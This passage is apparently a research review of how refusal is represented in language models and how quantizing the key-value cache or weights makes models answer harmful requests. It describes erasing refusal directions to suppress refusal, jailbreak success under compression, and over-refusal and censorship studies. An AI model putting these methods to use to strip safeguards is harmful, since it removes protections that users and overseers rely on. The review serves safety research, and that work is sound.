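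Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one refusal direction, the activations also became less aligned with another in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that leave each other unchanged in every layer. They found several, although those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together suppressed refusal more than erasing the difference of means. This suggests the directions affect partly separate mechanisms, though training them all on the same target answers may have limited how different they could be. According to Wollschläger and colleagues, Pan and colleagues also found multiple independent refusal directions in 2025, by studying how safety fine-tuning shifts activations.

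*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal. Some requests were harmful, while others were too vague or asked for something the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. This is weaker evidence of a shared component than it seems, because nearly all of the directions were computed by subtracting the average activation for the same harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and might share only whatever distinguishes the harmless prompts.

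Steering gives better evidence for a shared component. At the strengths Joad and colleagues report, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts, though the style of the refusals depended on the direction. Quite different directions could look equivalent under steering because they share a component. For example, a push of length 10 along a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to a shared refusal direction moves the activation by 5 along the shared one, which may be enough to cause a refusal.

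Joad and colleagues' results on removing directions are harder to interpret. In a mixed test set, removing Gemma's core safety direction turned only 1.8 per cent of refusals into answers, compared with 81.1 per cent for a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal. They see this as a sign of a shared core, but they also report that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on several safety sets, which is difficult to reconcile with the 1.8 per cent figure.

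They looked for the shared core with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a long learned list. Some latents appeared in all kinds of refusal and others in only one or a few. Each latent corresponds to a direction, so even a few latents can involve every coordinate.

Latents can also act as backups for each other. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, identified 110 latents that matter for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, 77 of which were inactive at first. They infer that these 77 switch on when others are suppressed. Coordinates could have backups too. If a model still refused after losing an outlier dimension, it might normally use that dimension for refusal and rely on something else when it is removed.

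Wang and colleagues measured steering dimensionality, the smallest number of directions that gives full control over both causing and suppressing refusals. They found that safety refusals need only one direction, which agrees with the concept cones, where any one of many directions is enough. Their higher number for refusal in general is less certain for Qwen2.5-3B, because erasing three or five directions made its answers less coherent, and incoherent answers counted as failures.

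These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. One direction can control safety refusals, many other directions would also work, and different kinds of refusal produce different average activations. The remaining dispute is whether models actually use several separate mechanisms to refuse. The combined effect of erasing independent directions supports this, but the evidence so far comes mainly from one small model.

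A cone also makes it harder to conclude that refusal depends on outlier dimensions. A weighted combination of five directions may have zeros in up to four outlier coordinates. That combination would still control refusal, even if the difference of means had large entries in those coordinates.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. The usual difference of means mixes recognition with refusal, because it compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Suppose that one coordinate is 1 when the request is harmful and another is 1 when the model refuses, and that both are otherwise 0. The usual difference is then (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1). Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmful requests gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which isolates refusal. A large entry in the usual refusal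 direction could therefore come from a coordinate that only tracks harm.

Several teams have separated detecting harm from refusing. Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for producing the refusal. Kazemi and colleagues found that the refusal neurons they identified in four Qwen3 models already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts before chat training. The researchers suggest that chat training changes when these neurons fire and connects them to refusal.

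Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 per cent of them in English and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. The refusal directions from different languages were nearly parallel, and erasing one language's direction also weakened refusal in the others. But harmful and harmless prompts were often less clearly separated outside English, so the model's failures in such languages seem to come mainly from poor recognition of harm.

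### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as refusing to translate a violent sentence. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama-3.1-8B. Erasing the ordinary refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent but reduced over-refusal by less. Steering with a separate direction for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the refusals of harmful requests.

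The over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction at layer 17. Both directions are calculated by subtracting the average activation for answered harmless requests, so their cosine would be 0.5 if that average and the two it is subtracted from were all equally far apart. The measured value is below this. Maskey and colleagues also found that over-refusals vary along more directions than harmful refusals do. This may partly reflect the mixture of tasks, because activations at middle layers form a separate cluster for each task. The steering result is stronger evidence that over-refusal needs its own treatment.

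### Political censorship and truthfulness

Models can also avoid a subject without refusing. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open models from five laboratories. In most of the models, removing a direction for politically sensitive topics ended the censorship and restored accurate answers. One model made up facts instead, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. Directions from one model did not work in another. In one model family, refusals fell to zero while slanted answers became more common, so a test that counts only refusals would miss the censorship.

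Frank also found that probes for political topics could reach 100 per cent accuracy, but so could probes trained on control data with no political content. So high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents a topic in a special way. The same caution applies to neurons or coordinates that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing the difference-of-means direction to remove refusal also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test whose questions invite common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 points in seven models. Directions they trained with a penalty for side effects reduced this loss by 40 per cent on average. Much of the loss is therefore avoidable and comes from the choice of direction.

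These experiments on over-refusal, censorship and truthfulness all study directions. For over-refusal and censorship, no one seems to have published a count of the coordinates involved or a comparison with the outlier dimensions. Researchers could do both with the directions they already have.

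## Refusal when the key-value cache is quantized

Rounding the numbers that a model stores during a conversation can make it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Outliers make this worse, mostly because they force coarser rounding on the numbers stored with them. There is much less evidence that the outliers themselves carry the refusal signal.

### How outliers make rounding coarser

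The key-value cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. In long conversations it takes up most of the memory in use, so the software that runs models often stores each entry in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

The simplest method, uniform quantization, rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With b bits, the grid has 2^b points. If the numbers span a range R, the spacing is

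Δ = R / (2^b − 1)

The software stores each number as the index of its grid point. It also stores Δ, the scale factor, once for each set of numbers that shares a grid.

Suppose one channel of the keys varies between −30 and 30 from token to token, while another varies between −1 and 1. If both share a 4-bit grid, the spacing is 60/15 = 4. Every value in the second channel is closer to 0 than to 4 or −4, so the whole channel rounds to 0. If each channel had its own scale factor, the first channel's spacing would still be 4, but the second's would be 2/15 ≈ 0.13, and most of its information would survive.

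Extra scale factors take up memory, so engineers limit how many they use. They can use one for a whole layer, one per token, one per channel, or one per group of, say, 64 channels.

### How many refusals the models lose

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. They rounded the cache but kept the weights at 16 bits. Their largest set of harmful requests was AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and a trained classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or a compliant answer. Their main measure is the flip rate:

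flip rate = (requests refused at 16 bits but answered after rounding) / (requests refused at 16 bits)

No single precision was safe for every model. On AdvBench, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 per cent at 3 bits but 91.8 per cent at 2 bits.

Xu and colleagues explain such sudden drops by how far requests lie above the threshold for refusal. If rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a request that is 3 above the threshold flips about 0.1 per cent of the time, and one that is 1 above flips 16 per cent of the time. When many requests have similar margins, they flip at about the same noise level. The same noise also pushes some requests from just below the threshold to above it, so the model starts refusing them. The flip rate does not count these, but we can work them out from the published refusal rates:

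| Model and precision | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity after rounding | Refusals at 16 bits (of 520) | Refusals after rounding | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.22 | 5.37 | 328 | 322 | 50 | 44 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 5.30 | 6.66 | 478 | 388 | 96 | 6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 6.43 | 30.96 | 484 | 501 | 8 | 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.52 | 44,985 | 515 | 52 | 465 | 2 |

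Mistral-7B's flip rate of 15.2 per cent is the paper's main example of a silent loss of safety. But the model gained almost as many refusals as it lost, so quantization seems to have changed its responses to borderline requests without weakening refusal much overall. A system prompt that told Mistral to refuse harmful requests cut the flip rate to 0.6 per cent, which makes sense if the prompt made those requests less borderline.

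Quantizing the cache damaged Qwen-2.5-7B's general abilities as well as its refusals. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 1,803, or 277 times its normal value. (Xu and colleagues report a 1,803-fold increase, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself.) The share of test prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 70 to 17 per cent. At 4 bits, the classifier recorded refusals for 97 per cent of harmless questions, even though Qwen answered most of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Human annotators who checked a sample also found that it had lost about 90 per cent of its refusals, so its replies can't all have been gibberish. But because the damage was so general, these results provide little evidence about refusal in particular.

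Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a clearer case of selective damage. It lost 96 refusals and gained only 6, while its perplexity rose by about a quarter. It refused 2 per cent of harmless questions both before and after rounding. LLaMA-3.1-8B shows that refusal is not always the first ability to fail. At 3 bits its perplexity nearly quintupled, but it refused more requests than before, and its refusals of harmless questions rose from 8 to 30 per cent.

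The measured loss of refusals also depends on how refusals are detected. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, compressed the cache by eviction, which deletes some stored tokens and leaves the others unrounded. In Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal rate fell from 98 to 80.5 per cent when measured by a filter for typical refusal phrases, but stayed at about 99 per cent when measured by a trained classifier. A human annotator agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases where the two disagreed, which indicates that the model was usually still refusing, but in different words.

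A trained classifier can make the opposite mistake and count garbled text as a refusal. LLaMA lost 18 refusals when Xu and colleagues rounded only its keys to 3 bits, but 8 when they rounded the values as well. On 16 prompts where the two results differed, the replies with both rounded averaged 76 characters and were much less coherent, so the apparent recovery came from garbled output.

Eviction can also cause real losses of refusal. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes how eviction can delete the harmful part of a jailbreak prompt, leaving later layers with too little evidence to trigger a refusal. Eviction involves no scale factors, so outliers are not necessarily the cause when a model loses refusals under compression.

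### Per-Channel Reduction

To locate the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and kept the rest at 16. On their own set of 63 prompts, rounding the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B removed 69 per cent of its refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding any one of 33 of the 48 layers removed more than 10 per cent. But Yi had refused only 34 of these prompts, so four lost refusals were enough to put a layer above 10 per cent. On AdvBench, rounding a single layer of Yi never removed more than 5.9 per cent.

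They then took the most damaging layer in each model and compared one scale factor for the whole layer with a separate one for each channel. They call the result Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale factor per channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale factor)

Qwen lost 33 refusals with a shared scale factor and 15 with separate ones, so its PCR is 1 − 15/33 = 55 per cent. Xu and colleagues use PCR and the layer scan to distinguish three ways in which refusal can fail:

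- Outlier-crushes-safety: the channels that matter for refusal have small ranges, and the shared grid erases them. Separate scale factors restore most refusals, so PCR is above 70 per cent.
- Outlier-as-safety: the channels that matter are themselves the outliers. Their spacing hardly changes when they get their own scale factors, so PCR is below 30 per cent.
- Multi-layer dilution: many layers contribute to the damage, so repairing one of them is not enough, whatever its PCR.

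The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages for the 63 prompts. The last column uses all 520 AdvBench prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek and Gemma, and 200 of them for the other models.

| Model | Lost with a shared scale factor | Lost with one per channel | PCR | PCR on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 of 34 | 3 | 40% | 89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 8 of 34 | 4 | 50% | 90% |
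| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 of 48 | 15 | 55% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 of 46 | 4 | 56% | 69% (different layer) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 of 51 | 3 | 70% | 73% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4 of 48 | 1 | 75% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 13 of 38 | 3 | 77% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 of 48 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27 of 52 | 2 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 of 56 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4 of 46 | 0 | 100% | 95% |

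The paper's main table gives PCRs from 50 to 100 per cent because it uses the AdvBench figure for Mixtral. No model's PCR is close to the outlier-as-safety range on either set of prompts. In most models, separate scale factors prevented more than half of the losses. This suggests that the outliers mainly harm refusal indirectly, by making the quantization grid too coarse for other channels.

The PCR of any one model is much less certain. Gemma's 100 per cent is based on three lost refusals in one set and one in the other. From one set to the other, Yi-1.5-9B's PCR changes from 50 to 90 per cent, and Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B swap ranks.

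*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, treats the three failure modes as a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal, and claims that post-training, not architecture, determines each model's place on it. The eleven models differ in too many other ways to establish this. The two Qwen models belong to the same series, yet their PCRs on the 63 prompts are 55 and 93 per cent.

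### The formula behind PCR

Xu and colleagues also derive a version of PCR for rounding errors in place of lost refusals. A rounding error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If every error in that interval is equally likely, the average squared error is Δ²/12. Let R be the largest range of any channel and R_c the range of channel c. The average squared error in channel c is then

shared scale factor: R² / (12(2^b − 1)²)

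own scale factor: R_c² / (12(2^b − 1)²)

Averaging over the set S of channels that matter for refusal and dividing the second error by the first cancels the constants, which leaves

PCR for errors = 1 − mean(R_S²) / R²

Here mean(R_S²) is the average squared range of the channels in S. If S contains only the channel of range 2 from the earlier example, the result is 1 − 4/3600, or about 99.9 per cent. If it contains only the channel of range 60, the result is 0.

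PCR can be fairly high even when some of the channels that matter for refusal are outliers. Suppose four channels matter for refusal, with ranges of 60, 2, 2 and 2. Their average squared range is 903, so the PCR is 1 − 903/3600 = 75 per cent, even though one of the four is the largest outlier in the layer. The measured PCRs therefore show that refusal does not lie only in the outlier channels, but some of it still could.

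The assumption about errors fails when a channel's range is smaller than one grid step. With a spacing of 4, the formula predicts an average squared error of 16/12 = 1.33. But the channel that varies between −1 and 1 is rounded to 0 everywhere, so the error is the lost value, and its average square is 0.33 if the values are evenly spread. The PCR changes little, from 99.9 to 99.6 per cent, but the error no longer resembles random noise because it cancels the signal exactly.

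Channels that are large but nearly constant cause another problem. A channel that always lies between 58 and 60 has a range of only 2, so it looks harmless under the formula, but a shared grid has to extend to 60 to include it. Massive activations in the residual stream are nearly constant in this way, and keys may have similar channels.

The paper's headline claim that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the whole representation also rests on assumed values of a ratio, α, rather than on a measurement. This ratio is the average squared activation per dimension in the directions that matter for refusal, divided by the average over all dimensions. If α is 0.01, the same noise is 100 times larger relative to the refusal signal than to the whole activation. Xu and colleagues chose values between 0.001 and 0.01 because these would explain why refusals can fall while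 perplexity stays about the same. A large outlier raises the overall average, so it lowers α for every direction that doesn't include it, whether or not that direction is related to safety.

The paper's explanation of low PCR also contradicts itself. It says in one place that safety channels with large ranges are already well resolved on a shared grid, so finer scale factors help little, but its conclusion says that shared scale factors crush these same channels. If the channels are well resolved, it is unclear why the model loses refusals at all.

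The two may be compatible if a channel's overall range is much larger than the difference that matters for refusal. Suppose a channel varies between 0 and 60 across tokens but differs by only 1 between harmful and harmless requests. Quantization levels spaced 4 apart would capture the overall variation but often hide the difference of 1. Giving the channel its own scale factor would not help, because the spacing would still be 4.

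### Repairs and what they show

Xu and colleagues use the layer scan and PCR to choose a repair that needs no retraining. The repair can keep the most damaging layers at 16 bits or give each group of 64 channels its own scale factor. Choosing it takes about 35 minutes on a GPU. In eight of their nine main models, the chosen repair prevented 52 to 98 per cent of the losses. The ninth, LLaMA-3.1-8B, had lost only four refusals at 4 bits.

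Keeping the first two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits cut its flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent and used 7 per cent more cache memory. Quantizing in groups of 64 channels lowered it only to 88.2 per cent. The same grouping lowered the flip rate from 91.8 to 2.7 per cent in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, and from 19.9 to 5.4 per cent in Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits. Since Yi's losses were fairly specific to refusal, its recovery is good evidence that sharing a coarse quantization grid across channels can damage refusal.

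It is less clear that PCR helped to choose the right repair. Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B had similar PCRs on the calibration prompts, but Yi got finer scale factors and Qwen got 16-bit layers. The paper's rules are to combine the two repairs when PCR is between 30 and 70 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also report that PCR correctly predicted, for every model, whether finer scale factors would help. This is a weak test, because finer scale factors usually reduce rounding errors whatever the cause of the lost refusals. A better test is whether PCR predicts how much they help. KIVI, an existing method, uses a separate scale factor for each key channel. At 2 bits, it prevented 22 per cent of the losses in DeepSeek-7B (PCR 88 per cent) and 97 per cent of those in Mistral-Small (PCR 75 per cent). Across the eight models tested, the rank correlation between PCR and the share of losses prevented is only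 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

### Rotating the outliers away

Rotation reduces outliers without adding scale factors. The software multiplies each key by a fixed orthogonal matrix before rounding it, which spreads a large entry across all the entries. One such matrix turns (60, 0, 0, 0) into (30, 30, 30, 30). In a vector of 128 entries, a single outlier shrinks by a factor of √128, or about 11. If the queries are rotated the same way, their dot products with the keys stay the same, so without rounding the rotation would have no effect.

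Xu and colleagues applied a rotation of this kind, modelled on a method called QuaRot, to four models. These are the flip rates on AdvBench at 2 bits:

| Model | PCR (63 prompts) | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% | 80.2% | 92.4% |

Gemma's refusals recovered at the same number of bits once rotation had spread out the large values, which strongly suggests that they had failed because of the coarse quantization grid. But Gemma's perplexity at 2 bits without rotation was 2,589, so rotation may have restored the model's general abilities, including refusal.

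Models with higher PCRs in the table benefit more from rotation, which Xu and colleagues take as support for their account. The AdvBench PCRs don't fit this pattern, because Mistral's is lower than those of LLaMA and Qwen, yet Mistral benefited more from rotation than either.

The paper explains Qwen's result by saying that rotation dilutes the outlier channels that carry its refusal signal, but this conflicts with the paper's own noise model. In that model, if rotation narrows the grid, the rounding errors shrink in every channel, including the former outliers. An outlier that sets the end of the grid may be an exception, because it can land almost exactly on a grid point and so may lose little precision without rotation and more with it. But Qwen's perplexity was about 53,000 at 2 bits without rotation, so the two versions being compared may both have been broken. At 4 bits, rotation lowered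 Qwen's flip rate from 90.3 to 78.6 per cent.

### Rounding only the outlier channels

The most direct evidence on whether outlier channels matter for refusal comes from experiments that rounded some of the channels in a layer and left the others at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues did this at the most damaging layer of two models and measured the flip rates on AdvBench:

| Channels rounded to 3 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B, first layer | Mistral-7B, layer 3 |
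|---|---|---|
| All | 82.9% | 22.3% |
| Largest 5% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| All except the largest 5% | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Random 50% | 49.3% | 10.4% |
| Smallest 50% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

In both models, most of the damage occurs even when the largest channels keep full precision. In Qwen, the largest 5 per cent still matter more than a random 5 per cent, so refusal, or something it depends on, seems to involve them. In Mistral, the difference between the two is only 20 lost refusals against 10. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding the outlier channels removed 6 of 34 refusals, while rounding all the others removed 3. Of all the models, Yi comes closest to showing that refusal depends mainly on outlier channels, but the counts are very small.

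Rounding the smaller half of Qwen's channels removed no refusals, so the channels that refusal depends on in this layer seem to be mostly fairly large ones, just below the top 5 per cent. This does not fit the simple explanation that outliers cause weak safety signals to be lost in rounding.

These comparisons depend on whether each subset kept the whole layer's scale factor or got a new one, which the paper does not specify. If the scale factor was new, the largest channels had much larger rounding errors than the random ones, and the smallest channels had hardly any. The experiment would then partly compare the sizes of the errors instead of the importance of the channels. Repeating it with an equal error in every channel would separate the two effects.

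Results with 8-bit floating-point numbers, or FP8, also suggest that large entries matter in Qwen. The steps between FP8 values grow with the size of the number. In the e5m2 format, a value near 60 can be off by up to 4, while a value near 3 can be off by at most 0.25. An outlier therefore does not erase the small values around it, and the largest errors fall on the outliers themselves. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B with e5m2 in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and the model lost 30 of 99 refusals. With e4m3, which has steps half as large, it lost 7. They did not report perplexity for these runs, so Qwen may have lost other abilities too.

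### Cache channels and residual dimensions

Even clear evidence that refusal depends on outlier channels in the key-value cache would not show that it depends on outlier dimensions in the residual stream, because each key channel is a weighted sum of many entries of the normalized residual stream. For example, if a token's normalized activation is (60, 2, 2, 2), a key channel with weights (0, 10, 10, 10) has the value 60, which makes it an outlier even though it gives the residual outlier zero weight. A channel with weights (0.01, 0, 0, 0) depends only on the residual outlier, but its value is 0.6.

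Keys determine only where later tokens attend, while values supply the information those tokens receive. Qwen lost 92.2 per cent of its refusals on AdvBench when Xu and colleagues rounded only its keys to 4 bits, compared with 0.6 per cent when they rounded only its values. In eight of their nine main models, rounding the keys alone accounted for at least three quarters of the damage. The rounded channels may therefore matter because they direct attention to the right parts of a request, even if they don't represent harm or refusal.

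To connect the cache to the refusal direction, Xu and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the residual stream at the last token, using the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 3 of Mistral-7B. They then measured how much of the cache's rounding error lay along it. The value was 7.50 in Qwen and 0.91 in Mistral, a ratio of 8.2, which they present as a link between damaged channels and lost refusals.

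The two kinds of vector have different lengths, however. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a token's key has 512 entries and its residual stream has 3,584, so one space must be mapped to the other before taking the dot product of a key error and a residual direction. The paper defines the error as the rounded cache entries minus the originals, but does not explain how it does this mapping.

Even if the conversion was sound, most of the difference comes from the size of the errors. Qwen's total error was 131.7 and Mistral's was 29.2, a ratio of 4.5. The share of the error along the refusal direction was only 1.8 times as large in Qwen. As cosines, the shares are about 0.06 for Qwen and 0.03 for Mistral. Random directions in spaces with as many dimensions as the models' keys would typically give about 0.04 and 0.03.

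The direction from Qwen's first layer is also doubtful. The last token is normally the same chat-template token in every prompt, and after one layer, attention has passed information from the request to it only once. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts at that point may reflect their wording more than a decision to refuse.

A better test would run the model with a quantized cache and trace how the errors affect the residual stream. It would measure how much the projection onto the refusal direction falls at the decision position, in the layers where that direction is known to control refusal. Measuring the change along random directions with the same variance would show whether the fall is specific to refusal. Restoring the outlier dimensions of the residual stream to their 16-bit values, and comparing the result with restoring an equal number of ordinary dimensions, would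 show whether the cache errors affect refusal through the outlier dimensions.

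## Refusal when the weights are quantized

Rounding a chat model's weights to 4 bits can raise or lower how often it refuses. The best-controlled study so far traces the change to the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one quantized copy to the next. It did not test whether the errors responsible involve outlier dimensions, and the other evidence on this is mixed.

### How weight quantizers treat outliers

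People who run models on laptops and phones usually round only the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits. An outlier activation then magnifies the rounding errors in the weights that multiply it, but it can't make the rounding grid coarser, as it can in a quantized key-value cache.

Suppose a block takes the dot product of the activation (60, 1, 2, 2) and the weights (0.3, 0.9, −0.6, 1.2), which gives 20.1. Rounding the weights to a grid with a spacing of 0.5 turns them into (0.5, 1.0, −0.5, 1.0), and the result becomes 32. The errors in the weights are (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2), all of similar size, but the first adds 12 to the result, while the other three together lower it by 0.1.

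Quantization methods treat outliers differently, so they lead to different predictions about refusal. LLM.int8(), the 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues, rounds both weights and activations but does the arithmetic for outlier coordinates at 16 bits. Refusal should survive almost intact if it depends on those coordinates, but it should also survive if it doesn't, because 8-bit rounding does little damage anywhere.

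SmoothQuant, which also rounds activations, belongs to a family of methods that rescale activations and weights in opposite directions so that their product stays the same (Wee, Kim and colleagues, *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, 2025). Dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns (60, 1, 2, 2) into (6, 1, 2, 2), which allows a rounding grid ten times finer. The ordinary coordinates become more precise, but the outlier does not, because an error of 0.1 in the 6 is equivalent to an error of 1 in the original 60. SmoothQuant should therefore preserve refusals that depend on ordinary coordinates and do little for those that depend on outliers.

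AWQ rounds only the weights. It uses sample text to find the channels with important activations, then scales their weights up before rounding and their activations down by the same factor (tianpan.co blog, 2026). In the example, tripling the first weight from 0.3 gives 0.9, which rounds to 1.0, and the activation falls from 60 to 20. Their product is 20 and the exact value is 18, so the error falls from 12 to 2. If refusal depends on outliers, AWQ should preserve it better than plain rounding with the same number of bits.

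These predictions apply to activations after normalization, because the weights multiply those activations. A low learned gain may have shrunk a residual-stream outlier to an ordinary size during normalization.

### Why audits disagree

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested AWQ alongside QUIK, which leaves the most salient weight vectors unrounded, and QUIP#, which mixes the weights and then rounds them in groups. The table shows how many replies to 1,067 difficult questions a judge model rated as safe, with each method at 4 bits:

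| Model | Unquantized | AWQ | QUIK | QUIP# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 89.5% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.8% | 83.1% | 76.4% | 79.5% |

Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that QUIK did well on Llama because the weights it leaves unrounded contain some of the model's safety abilities. This fits the idea that refusal depends on outliers, but QUIK was the least safe method for Mistral. QUIK also damaged Mistral more generally, cutting the share of factual questions it answered correctly from 72 to 52 per cent, while AWQ cut it only to 71. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence against the idea, and the Llama result is only one case in its favour.

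*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but rounding explains only part of them. Attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time before quantization and 42.4 per cent after 4-bit AWQ. The higher figure was measured with altered sampling settings, which alone raised the attack success rate on the unquantized model to 29.8 per cent.

The other three methods in that audit also fine-tune the model. With harmless fine-tuning data, attacks succeeded 18.5, 16.9 and 42.3 per cent of the time at 4 bits, and 17.1, 15.1 and 41.7 per cent at 8 bits. An 8-bit grid is 17 times finer than a 4-bit grid over the same range, so rounding should have done far less damage at 8 bits. The similar rates suggest that fine-tuning caused most of the loss of refusal.

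*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of these combinations were quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or with GPTQ, which adjusts weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. In seven of the 11, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of other answers fell by less than 2 points or improved. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, never changed the refusal rate, as measured by a judge model, by more than 3 points.

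We would not expect this if refusal depended mainly on outliers, because AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations, while Q4_K_M, in its basic form, ignores activations. However, Q4_K_M also uses slightly more bits per weight. The largest losses are questionable too. Llama-3.2-1B lost more than 60 points of refusal, but its quality score rose by 8 points. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the versions may have differed in some other way, such as their software or chat format.

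Some audits instead find that models refuse more after quantization. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites Prasad and Pal's *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) for this result. Kaya also reports that an expanded version of the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, with 66 quantized variants, found no quantization method that was consistently safest.

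The disagreement may arise partly because some requests lie further above the refusal threshold than others, as in the cache experiments. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that models kept refusing overtly harmful requests at low precision while their open-ended answers became more biased. It suggests that overtly harmful requests lie well above the threshold.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama examined margins in 16 language models in 2026. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they found that a margin m becomes roughly

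m′ ≈ c·m + b

after quantization, with c usually below 1. Suppose that c = 0.8 and b = −0.3. A request with a margin of 5 keeps a margin of 3.7, so the model still refuses, while one with a margin of 0.3 drops to −0.06 and gets an answer. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a decision, because 0.8 times a positive number is still positive. It only leaves the decision easier to reverse through the offset b or random error.

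*Sirius-Tiamat* studied a model that makes a decision in one pass instead of writing a reply. Rounding its weights barely shrank the margins but moved the offset b from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. If b can be positive or negative in chat models, quantizing to the same number of bits could make one model refuse less and another refuse more.

### The refusal direction barely changes

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) recomputed the refusal direction in compressed versions of the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models. In models quantized with LLM.int8() and AWQ, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 0.996 with the original. The best direction still came from the same layer and token position, and it still controlled refusal.

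A cosine of 0.99 means that rounding cannot have completely erased any coordinate that held more than 2 per cent of the direction's squared length. Erasing a coordinate that held a fifth of it would have lowered the cosine to √0.8, or about 0.89. But LLM.int8() and AWQ both protect outliers, so this does not show what would happen without that protection.

Chhabra and Khalili suggest that a stable refusal direction explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones, in which many weights are set to zero. The cosine for pruned models was between 0.34 and 0.90. But most of the pruned models' directions came from a different layer or token position, and directions can differ between layers and positions even within one model. In one pruned Llama-3 model, where the layer and position stayed the same, the cosine was 0.90.

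The refusal direction can also stay the same while refusals disappear. Kadadekar found cosines above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested, including those that had lost the most refusals. Suppose the average reading along the refusal direction is 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and that the model refuses above 2. If rounding lowers both averages by 1.5, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the refusal direction. But harmful requests now average 1.5, so the model answers most of them.

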